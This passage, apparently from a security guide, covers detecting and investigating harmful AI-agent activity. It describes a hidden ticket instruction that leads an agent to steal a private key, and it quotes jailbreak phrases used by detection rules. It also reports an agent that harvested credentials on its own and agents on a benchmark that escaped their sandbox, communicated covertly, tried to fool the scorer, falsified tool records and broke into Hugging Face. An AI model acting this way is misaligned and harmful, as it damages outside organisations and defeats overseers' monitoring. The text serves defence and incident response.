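
1. **Screening.** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, looks for signs such as injection phrases, requests that involve credentials, and risky combinations of harmless steps. Its instructions are to close only clearly benign cases and to pass on anything doubtful.
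2. **Analysis.** Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, investigates the cases that remain. It can look up the source code of an MCP tool, notes on known attack techniques, and the company's policies, and it chooses which of these to consult.

Before deployment, a separate system called the Explorer generates variations on known attacks and tries them in a sandbox. It adds the most useful ones to the notes that the analysis stage uses.

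### ADR's results on two benchmarks

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, ADR-Bench, with 302 tasks, 42 malicious and 260 benign. The tasks use 133 MCP servers and average 28.5 tool calls. The researchers also ran ADR on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, and compared it with three existing detectors.

| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks found, of 42 | ADR-Bench: false alarms, of 260 | AgentDojo: attacks found, of 38 | AgentDojo: false alarms, of 55 |
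|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ADR did best on both AgentDojo and ADR-Bench, but its developers also built ADR-Bench. LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards from Meta, detected 37 of 38 attacks on AgentDojo and only 8 of 42 on ADR-Bench, so a detector's score depends heavily on the test. ADR raised false alarms on 5.5% of AgentDojo's benign tasks but none on ADR-Bench.

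ADR found all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five that abused permissions. It may have missed the other four because session files often don't show which permissions an agent should have had, but five attacks are too few to be sure.

### What the ablations measure

Li and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that each remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They removed the screening stage, and then each of the three sources that the analysis stage can consult. They report recall, the share of attacks found, as a decimal. The table adds the fraction that matches each decimal.

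| Part removed | Reported recall | Matching fraction | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.667 | 28 of 42 | 0 |
| Screening | 0.805 | 33 of 41 | 2 |
| Source code | 0.571 | 24 of 42 | 5 |
| Threat intelligence | 0.585 | 24 of 41 | 2 |
| Company policies | 0.675 | 27 of 40 | 0 |

Three of the recall values can't come from 42 attacks. For example, 0.805 falls between 33/42 (0.786) and 34/42 (0.810). One or two malicious tasks probably dropped out of those runs, perhaps because they failed to finish, but Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their released code also lists 303 tasks, while the paper lists 302, so anyone repeating the test should count the malicious tasks first.

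The false alarm counts in the last three rows are calculated from the reported F1 scores. F1 combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct. It equals 2*T* / (2*T* + *F* + *M*), where *T* is the number of attacks found, *F* the number of false alarms and *M* the number of attacks missed. Without source code, *T* is 24, *M* is 18 and F1 is 0.676. The numerator is then 48, so the denominator must be 71 and *F* must be 5.

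Without source code, ADR missed four more attacks and raised about five false alarms. Removing threat intelligence lowered recall by a similar amount, but the threat intelligence notes follow the same 17 attack techniques as the benchmark, so they might help less against new techniques. Removing the policies had no clear effect. A difference of one or two attacks could be chance, especially since some tasks are missing.

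ADR found at least five more attacks without its screening stage. The stage evidently dismissed some real attacks as harmless, even though it is supposed to forward anything doubtful. Keeping it reduced the average cost per task from $0.031 to $0.024 and avoided two false alarms.

All of these experiments kept the prompts, the reasoning and the tool results. They measure how much it helps to look up outside information when that text is already available, so they don't show how much a company gains by capturing prompts. To measure that gain, researchers would have to run the same detector on the same sessions with and without the text. Comparing ADR's 67% with AgentSpy's 78% would not measure it, because the attacks differ and AgentSpy's figure counts only attacks that the agent carried out.

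### The alerts at Uber

Uber had run ADR for over ten months when Li and colleagues described it, and it had reached more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts labelled the sessions that ADR sent to them for review:

| Label | Share of alerts | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or harmful | 34% | An exposed credential |
| True but not malicious | 17% | A test by Uber's own security staff |
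| False | 49% | A long session on a large, multi-file codebase |

Not all of the 34% are attacks, since an employee can expose a password by pasting it into a prompt. By 2026, volume had passed 200,000 sessions a day. Slides by Li and colleagues from that year list leaked secrets as the most common problem and call prompt injection "surprisingly rare in production". A company can count only the injections it finds, so the true number may be higher.

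Li and colleagues give two reasons why the deployment differs so much from the benchmark. The first is that the benchmark covers a broad range of attacks, while real incidents are mostly leaked credentials. The second is that many of the "false" alerts were cautious referrals of complicated sessions, which analysts then found to be benign. The first reason is fair. The second explains how the false alarms arose, but analysts still had to read a long session to clear each one.

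The zero on the benchmark is the share of benign sessions that raised an alert, while the 49% at Uber is the share of alerts that were false, so the two figures are compatible. When attacks are rare, a detector can do very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and 10 of them are malicious. GuardAgent had the lowest false-alarm rate of the three baselines on ADR-Bench, at 30 in 260. At that rate, it would raise about 1,153 false alarms a day on the 9,990 benign sessions. It found 9 of 42 attacks on the benchmark, so it would catch about two of the 10 malicious sessions.

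The share of alerts that point to real attacks is *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. For GuardAgent, this is about 0.2%, or one in every 540 alerts.

ADR raised no false alarms in 260 benign tasks, but by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to testing logs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3/260, or 1.15%. That rate would produce about 115 false alarms a day.

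| Rates used | False alarms a day | Attacks found a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR, no false alarms | 0 | 6.7 | 100% |
| ADR, upper bound of 3/260 | 115 | 6.7 | 5.5% |
| ADR, as on AgentDojo | 545 | 10 | 1.8% |
| GuardAgent | 1,153 | 2.1 | 0.2% |
| ALRPHFS | 1,306 | 4.0 | 0.3% |
| LlamaFirewall | 1,537 | 1.9 | 0.1% |

If an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm, 115 of them take more than nine hours, which is longer than one person's working day. GuardAgent's 1,153 would take about 12 people a full day. Five minutes is optimistic for the long coding sessions that produced many of Uber's false alarms.

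For half of its alerts to be real, ADR could raise only about seven false alarms a day in this example, a rate of 0.07%. A benchmark would need about 4,500 benign sessions without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. A company with 10,000 sessions a day can more easily run a detector on its own traffic for a week and count the alerts. That count will also reflect its own staff's work, which no public benchmark can do.

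The share of alerts that are real also depends on the assumed 10 attacks a day. With one attack a day and ADR's upper bound, about 0.6% of alerts would be real, even though the detector's accuracy hadn't changed.

### Matching the alert to the evidence it needs

A company can reduce false alarms by giving each rule the evidence it needs. The table gives one rule for each level of evidence.

| Evidence | Rule | Likely false alarm |
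|---|---|---|
| Metadata | An AI tool opens a file that stores credentials | A developer asked for help with that file |
| Content | A Copilot prompt contains words common in attempts to bypass its safeguards | A user writes "ignore my last email" |
| Organisational context | An agent opens a private key after reading text from an outside author, without a recorded approval or a scheduled security test | A customer's harmless ticket happens to precede routine use of the key |

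#### Metadata

Metadata is enough when an action is wrong whatever the reason for it, such as opening a private key against company policy.

Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* is a published rule of this kind. Every five minutes it searches for file events where the process has a name such as claude, cursor or codex, and the file has a name such as credentials, Cookies or .zshrc. Version 4 would probably miss the theft of the engineer's key, for three reasons:

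- The description mentions SSH keys, but the file names in the query don't include id_rsa or any other usual name for a private key.
- Apart from a few agents that run under Node.js, the query matches only the AI tool's own process name, so it ignores a Python script that the agent starts.
- On Linux, the rule receives events for creating files but not for opening them.

A team could add the missing names and include processes that the agent starts. Elastic (2026) also has a rule that moves an existing endpoint alert up the queue by marking it as critical if the process or its direct parent is an AI tool. If the agent starts a shell, the shell starts a script, and the script starts an upload program, this rule would not apply to the upload program because its direct parent is the script.

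A metadata rule can also use the result of another party's content check. For example, a rule based on Copilot's injection flag would work without the text, because Microsoft has already checked it, but the company would depend on Microsoft's detector.

#### Content

A rule needs a session's content when the same action can follow from a proper or an improper request. Splunk, which sells a widely used SIEM, publishes an experimental rule for Copilot prompts. According to Splunk's *Detection*, the rule searches for phrases such as "pretend you are" and "bypass" and scores each match. The word "ignore" alone scores high enough to flag a prompt. The rule is off by default, and someone has to export the prompts from eDiscovery before it can search them.

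Even with perfect wording, this rule would miss the hidden instruction in the engineer's ticket, because it checks only what users type, and she typed only a request for a summary. A better rule for agents would search tool results for commands that the agent later runs. That rule would also raise false alarms, since coding agents often read a project's installation instructions and properly follow them.

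#### Organisational context

The third rule in the table avoids many of those alarms by checking who wrote the text. It wouldn't apply in the benign story, where the ticket came from a colleague, but it would in the malicious one, where the ticket came from an outsider and nobody had approved any use of the key. Only this rule separates the two stories, though it requires the author's identity from the ticket service and up-to-date lists of approvals and tests. It would also miss an attacker who had taken over a colleague's account.

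Some alerts can't work without context. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes an unapproved agent and a harmless program that run the same script with the same shell and connect in the same pattern, but to different remote services. A rule based on behaviour alone must flag both or neither, because authorisation depends on the tool's identity and the company's policy.

Context can also clear alerts that are correct but unimportant. Splunk warns that business travel can trigger another of its Copilot rules, which uses sign-in records, and a travel calendar could explain some of those alerts. At Uber, a register of planned security tests could have explained most of the 17% of alerts that were true but not malicious. Each entry in the register should name the accounts and dates involved, because a blanket exception for the security team would make it easier for an attacker using one of the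 team's accounts to go unnoticed.

### The case for simple rules

Uber's most precise published result from live use came from a check that uses no AI model. ADR had found hundreds of exposed credentials, more than analysts could review by hand, and many of these credentials had already left the company by the time an alert appeared. Uber therefore added a hook that scans each prompt before the agent program sends it to the model. The hook looks for the fixed patterns of known credentials and for random-looking strings, and can block the prompt.

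The hook flagged 212 unique credentials, of which 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%. Li and colleagues don't say how many credentials it missed, so the precision doesn't measure how well it prevents leaks. But because the hook acts before the prompt leaves the laptop, it can stop a leak that ADR would report up to an hour later.

Older endpoint rules can be useful too. In their slides, Li and colleagues describe an agent that couldn't log in because a certificate had expired. It should have asked the user to log in again, but it collected credentials, found SSH keys and explored other development machines, and the EDR software raised alerts. Nobody had attacked the agent, so a search for injected instructions would have found nothing.

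Fixed rules are also easier to test and explain, and a vendor can't change their results by updating a model. Hidden text in a ticket claiming that the security team has approved an action won't affect a file-access rule, but it might mislead a model that reads the session, a risk that Li and colleagues acknowledge. They rerun their benchmarks before changing a model or prompt, which should show a general decline in performance but may not show a new way to mislead the detector.

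At ADR's benchmark cost of $0.024 per task, model-based screening would also cost $240 a day for 10,000 daily sessions and $4,800 a day, or about $1.75 million a year, for 200,000. Actual costs could differ because real sessions may be longer or shorter than the benchmark's tasks and model prices change.

Simple rules can't replace the model entirely. Li and colleagues found that rules fail when an attack depends on what a tool does or on how several steps fit together, and the backdoor AgentSpy missed shows the same weakness. A sensible start is to write fixed rules for actions the company forbids outright, block known credential patterns in prompts, and use a model on sessions that combine text from outsiders with access to something sensitive. The model then reads far fewer sessions and has fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

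The team should run each new rule for a week or two without sending its alerts to anyone, and count how many it would have raised. It should also plant its own attacks to find out what the rules miss. Reading a random sample of sessions that raised no alert is a poor substitute. If the rules miss three attacks among 10,000 sessions, a sample of 300 has about a 9% chance of including any of them.

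## Reconstructing an incident from several logs

An alert often comes from a single record. An analyst who decides that the alert matters still has to find out what happened before and after it. The evidence may be in the agent's telemetry, the EDR system, the network logs and the service that the agent contacted. These systems use different identifiers and clocks, and they delete their records after different periods.

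### A procedure for joining records

1. Preserve the records. List everything that may cover the incident, with its expiry date, and copy whatever expires soonest. Also save things that people or software can change, such as the ticket's text, the agent's memory and its permissions. Compute a hash of each copy, and note who made it and when. Do this before anyone rebuilds a machine or deletes an account.
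2. Fix the time range. Start from the suspicious action and search backwards for the same account, credential, file and session until they stop appearing. Convert all times to UTC. To measure a system's clock error, perform a test action and compare the times.
3. Join the records. Use shared identifiers first, then rare values such as a file's hash or an unusual hostname. Match by time alone only if nothing else is available.
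4. Mark the gaps. Give each missing record its own row in the timeline, with the reason if anyone knows it.
5. Grade each link. A shared identifier justifies high confidence, a few matching details and a close time justify medium, and time alone justifies low.

Grading each link separately matters because small doubts add up. If an account of an incident depends on six links, each 95% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the whole account has only about a 74% chance of being right.

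### The ticket as a joined timeline

The table applies the procedure to the malicious version of the engineer's case, with invented values.

| Time (UTC) | Source | Record | Link to other rows | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02.1 | Agent telemetry | Prompt: "Summarise ticket BUILD-412" | Starting point | |
| 09:14:05.6 | Ticket service | Engineer's account reads BUILD-412 | Account, ticket number and time | Medium |
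| 09:14:05.8 | Agent telemetry | Ticket fetch succeeds, 3,900 bytes | Same prompt.id as the prompt | High |
| 09:14 | Gap | Text of the ticket, which somebody edited at 11:40 | | |
| 09:14:11.3 | Agent telemetry | Engineer approves a command that creates and runs `login-diag-7.sh` | Same prompt.id | High |
| 09:14:11.5 | EDR | Process 4127 runs `login-diag-7.sh` | Script name, parent process and time | High |
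| 09:14:11.6 | EDR | Process 4127 opens the private key | Same process | High |
| 09:14:11.9 | Network log | Laptop connects to the ticket service from port 52114 | EDR lists that port under process 4127 | High |
| 09:14:12.4 | Ticket service | Engineer's account uploads a 411-byte attachment | Account, network address and time | Medium |

The ticket service's clock was 1.9 seconds fast, and the table corrects for this. Without the correction, the service would appear to have sent the ticket after the agent received it.

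The analyst still has to establish whether the attachment contains the key and whether the ticket's text led to the command. She can check the first by comparing the two files. For the second, she needs the ticket's text as it stood at 09:14. The ticket service may keep an edit history, and the outsider's original email may still be in the support mailbox with its white text intact.

### Matching by time when several agents run

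Suppose a second agent on the engineer's laptop is uploading a build report to the same service. If the service logs only the account, network address and time of each upload, the analyst will find two nearly identical entries half a second apart. She can't tell from those entries which agent sent the key.

The chance of matching an upload to the wrong agent's tool call rises quickly with the number of agents running. Suppose each agent makes a tool call every ten seconds on average, at random moments, and the analyst treats any call within two seconds before or after the upload as a possible match. With *k* agents running, the other agents make an average of 0.4(*k* − 1) calls in that four-second window, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − e^(−0.4(*k* − 1)).

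| Agents running | False candidate in a 4-second window | False candidate in a 0.5-second window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 5% |
| 4 | 70% | 14% |
| 10 | 97% | 36% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 61% |

A narrower window helps only if the clocks agree to within a quarter of a second. If they don't, the analyst may exclude the true match and accept a false one. Real agents can also be harder to separate than those in this model, because agents that start on the same timer tend to act at the same time.

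The port number in the engineer's timeline avoids the problem, since two programs on her laptop can't connect to the same destination from the same port at once. A separate identity for each agent would help too, if the ticket service logged it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI models can exploit software flaws. The agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, have each published an account of the incident, and each worked from different records.

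#### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The company had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. It could already tell that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a more detailed timeline that Hugging Face published later. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used, and matched them to the company's own platform logs. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

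That range begins about two days before the first confirmed disclosure from a Hugging Face production server, which OpenAI's technical report dates to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. A search that started with the first production access would have missed the preparation.

#### What OpenAI's records added

OpenAI knew which models were running and which tasks they had, and it could trace their behaviour back for months. Its timeline starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to Artifactory, an internal server that supplied software packages. The report also describes three warnings before the breach:

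- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on the server, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

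Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such warnings. That is slightly harsh about 5 July, when responders did a good deal. But OpenAI admits that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was, even though its responders had identified the board more than a week earlier.

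#### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI hadn't yet recognised its own part in the intrusion. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI. Staff linked the activity to ExploitGym but not to Hugging Face.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account on another company's storage service. They contacted Hugging Face, and three details matched:

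- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.
- The hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- The same storage account had appeared there too.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies the credential match as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. That match alone would have been weaker evidence than this suggests, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in public, where another attacker could have found them too. The hostname and storage account also matched, which made a coincidence very unlikely, and none of the three matches depended on timing. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why the hostname hadn't led Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner.

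#### What METR concluded about motive

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on records that Hugging Face didn't have and reached a different conclusion. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

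METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Many of the agents were also confident that their tasks were impossible, which would make searching for genuine solutions pointless. OpenAI's figures support this, since 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 (out of 898) that no model had ever solved.

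METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that already had the answers kept going. A download of benchmark files would look much the same in Hugging Face's logs under either explanation. OpenAI's report was informed by METR's work but still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. Some of the 700 agents may have wanted to do that, since they need not all have had the same motive.

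METR's evidence also has limits. Reasoning text doesn't reliably show what caused an action, and METR's staff couldn't read most of it themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the staff didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. METR saw no deliberate deception by the model but wasn't confident that its staff would have noticed any.

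The model's cyber safeguards hindered the analysis until OpenAI gave METR access without them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. A security team that plans to use an AI model in investigations should test it on such material first.

#### Gaps in METR's records

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

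To test coverage, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts contained only a little over 90% of that activity because parts of many were missing. Any company can run this test on its own logs by sampling known effects and trying to trace each one to an agent. If a team traced 98 out of 100, the true share could be between about 93% and 99.8%.

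METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had falsified some of the recorded tool calls, apparently as small tests. OpenAI, however, says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. These statements could both be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, but neither report explains whether they are. An investigator should therefore check any important tool result in those transcripts against another source.

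The main claims about the breach deserve different levels of confidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Matching credentials, hostname and storage account in two companies' investigations | High |
| About 700 agents took part | Transcripts and messages, analysed largely by an AI model | Medium |
| They mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Their messages and reasoning | Medium |
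| Nobody altered the saved message board | METR found failed attempts, but OpenAI copied the board after agents had gained administrator access | Low to medium |

### What remains after 84 days

Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days. An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, but the Australian government did not receive a report until 10 September, 84 days later. OpenAI may have discovered the access earlier, so discovery may have taken less time than that.

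Suppose a company kept its agents' text for 30 days, and one of its agents did something similar on 18 June, which the company also learned of on 10 September.

| Record | What the company has on 10 September |
|---|---|
| Prompts, responses and tool calls in a 30-day store | Nothing from before 11 August |
| Transcripts on the laptop, with the same limit | Nothing from before 11 August |
| Metadata with 180-day retention | The event, until 15 December |
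| A ticket or file that the agent changed | The current version, and perhaps an edit history |
| Logs of the outside service | Whatever the other organisation kept and will share |

The text from 18 June would have expired on 18 July, 54 days before anyone looked for it. The analyst could still show that a session took place and perhaps which account it used, but probably not what the user had asked for or what the agent had read.

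Even keeping logs for 90 days may not be enough. OpenAI recognised its part in the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, 91 days after the first event in its timeline, so a 90-day store would have deleted the record of that event the day before. For agents that can reach other organisations' systems, a sensible target would be to keep metadata for a year and text for at least six months, where privacy rules allow it.

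### Append-only storage and hash chains

Keeping records for long enough is of little use if someone can change them unnoticed. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, grade a log's protection on four levels:

| Level | Protection | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with write access can change a record without leaving a trace |
| 1 | Append-only | The store accepts new records but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones |
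| 2 | Hash-chained | A change to one record breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can check the records without trusting the system that made them |

A hash chain computes *h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ), where *r*ᵢ is record number *i* and *H* is the hash function. Suppose an attacker changes the fourth of nine records so that the engineer appears to have refused the command. To hide the change, the attacker has to recompute the fourth through ninth hashes.

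An attacker with full control of a hash-chained log can alter a record and recompute every later hash, or delete the last three records and leave a shorter chain that passes every check. The usual defence is to send the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes, so that an investigator can detect any change to records from before the last copy. Signatures also help if the signing key isn't on the machine the attacker controls. These protections are best combined, because append-only storage prevents deletions that a chain alone could miss.

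This protection is fast enough for ordinary use. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, chained record. In 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. By comparison, a model usually takes at least a second to respond.

#### Why an intact log may be incomplete

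Even a perfect hash chain can lack an event that nobody recorded, such as the upload by the engineer's script. Shah and Kathrotia accept that, under their own design, an attacker can still cause such gaps by steering an agent towards a channel that nobody logs or by flooding the logging system with events. The Hugging Face case shows how easily activity can end up on an unlogged channel. METR's copy of the main message board missed some communication because agents also passed files through outside services.

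A log can also record every event but lack a field an investigator needs. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule-checking program. The logs never included times and rarely included approvals, so the program couldn't properly check any rule that depended on earlier events.

If a company requires approval before an agent emails an outsider, but its log has no field for approvals, the log can't show whether the agent broke the rule. Nian and colleagues call this result "undecidable" to distinguish it from compliance and violation. An incident report should make the same distinction, because readers can easily take "no violation found" to mean that the agent complied.

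It helps to log the start and end of each stage of the agent's work, including approvals and retries. If the logs show that an approval stage began but not that it ended, the analyst knows something is missing. Without these markers, the analyst can't tell whether a stage never happened or just wasn't recorded.

### Recovering information when logs are missing

Nian and colleagues also report on a way to recover some information after the logs have gone. It applies when several agents write parts of one text, such as a report, and somebody later removes their names. The method, implicit execution tracing, has to be in place before the agents start:

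1. As each agent writes, software slightly shifts its choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key for that agent.
2. An auditor who holds the keys later scans the finished text for these patterns, one short stretch at a time.
3. Where the pattern changes, the auditor marks a boundary between two agents' work.

The researchers tested groups of four to six agents arranged as a chain, a star and a tree.

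| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens attributed to the right agent | 81.8% to 86.7% |
| Overlap between recovered and true segments | 0.814 to 0.843, where 1 is perfect |
| Similarity of the recovered order of agents to the true order | 0.912 to 0.949, where 1 is perfect |
| Agents identified after removal of all identifiers | 21.5% to 24.5%, against 0% to 4.2% for other methods |

The last row is hard to interpret because the main text doesn't define the measure. Guessing at random among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if the score is simple accuracy, it is no better than chance. But the other methods scored far below chance, which suggests that the measure is stricter than simple accuracy.

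At best, the method recovers only who wrote which part of a text and in what order. It can't recover a tool call or a file access, show whether an agent followed a rule, or repair a record that someone has altered. It wouldn't help in the engineer's case, because only one agent was involved and the question is what the ticket contained. A company is more likely to fill such a gap from another organisation's logs, a mailbox or a backup.

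### Record-keeping duties

Few legal duties are specific to AI agents. Most that apply to them depend on the company's industry or how it uses the agent. The table gives three examples.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What they must keep | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants | Automatically generated logs under their control, for at least six months unless other law says otherwise | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
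| New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial services | Banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's financial regulator, with exemptions for small ones | Audit trails for detecting and responding to attacks, for three years | Already in force |
| PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard | Companies that handle card data, usually by contract | Audit logs for 12 months, with the latest three months ready to search | Already in force |

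The European dates are later than those the Act first set. The change took effect on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Coding agents and office copilots are not normally high-risk, but a copilot that managers use to rank job applicants could be.

Other rules limit how long a company can keep its records. European data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and transcripts contain a lot of it. A company that keeps transcripts for six months should be able to explain why it needs them for that long, and should delete them when the six months end.

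In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit generally has to suspend that schedule and preserve the relevant records, which can include an agent's transcripts. If the vendor deletes transcripts after a fixed 30 days, the company has to export them before then.
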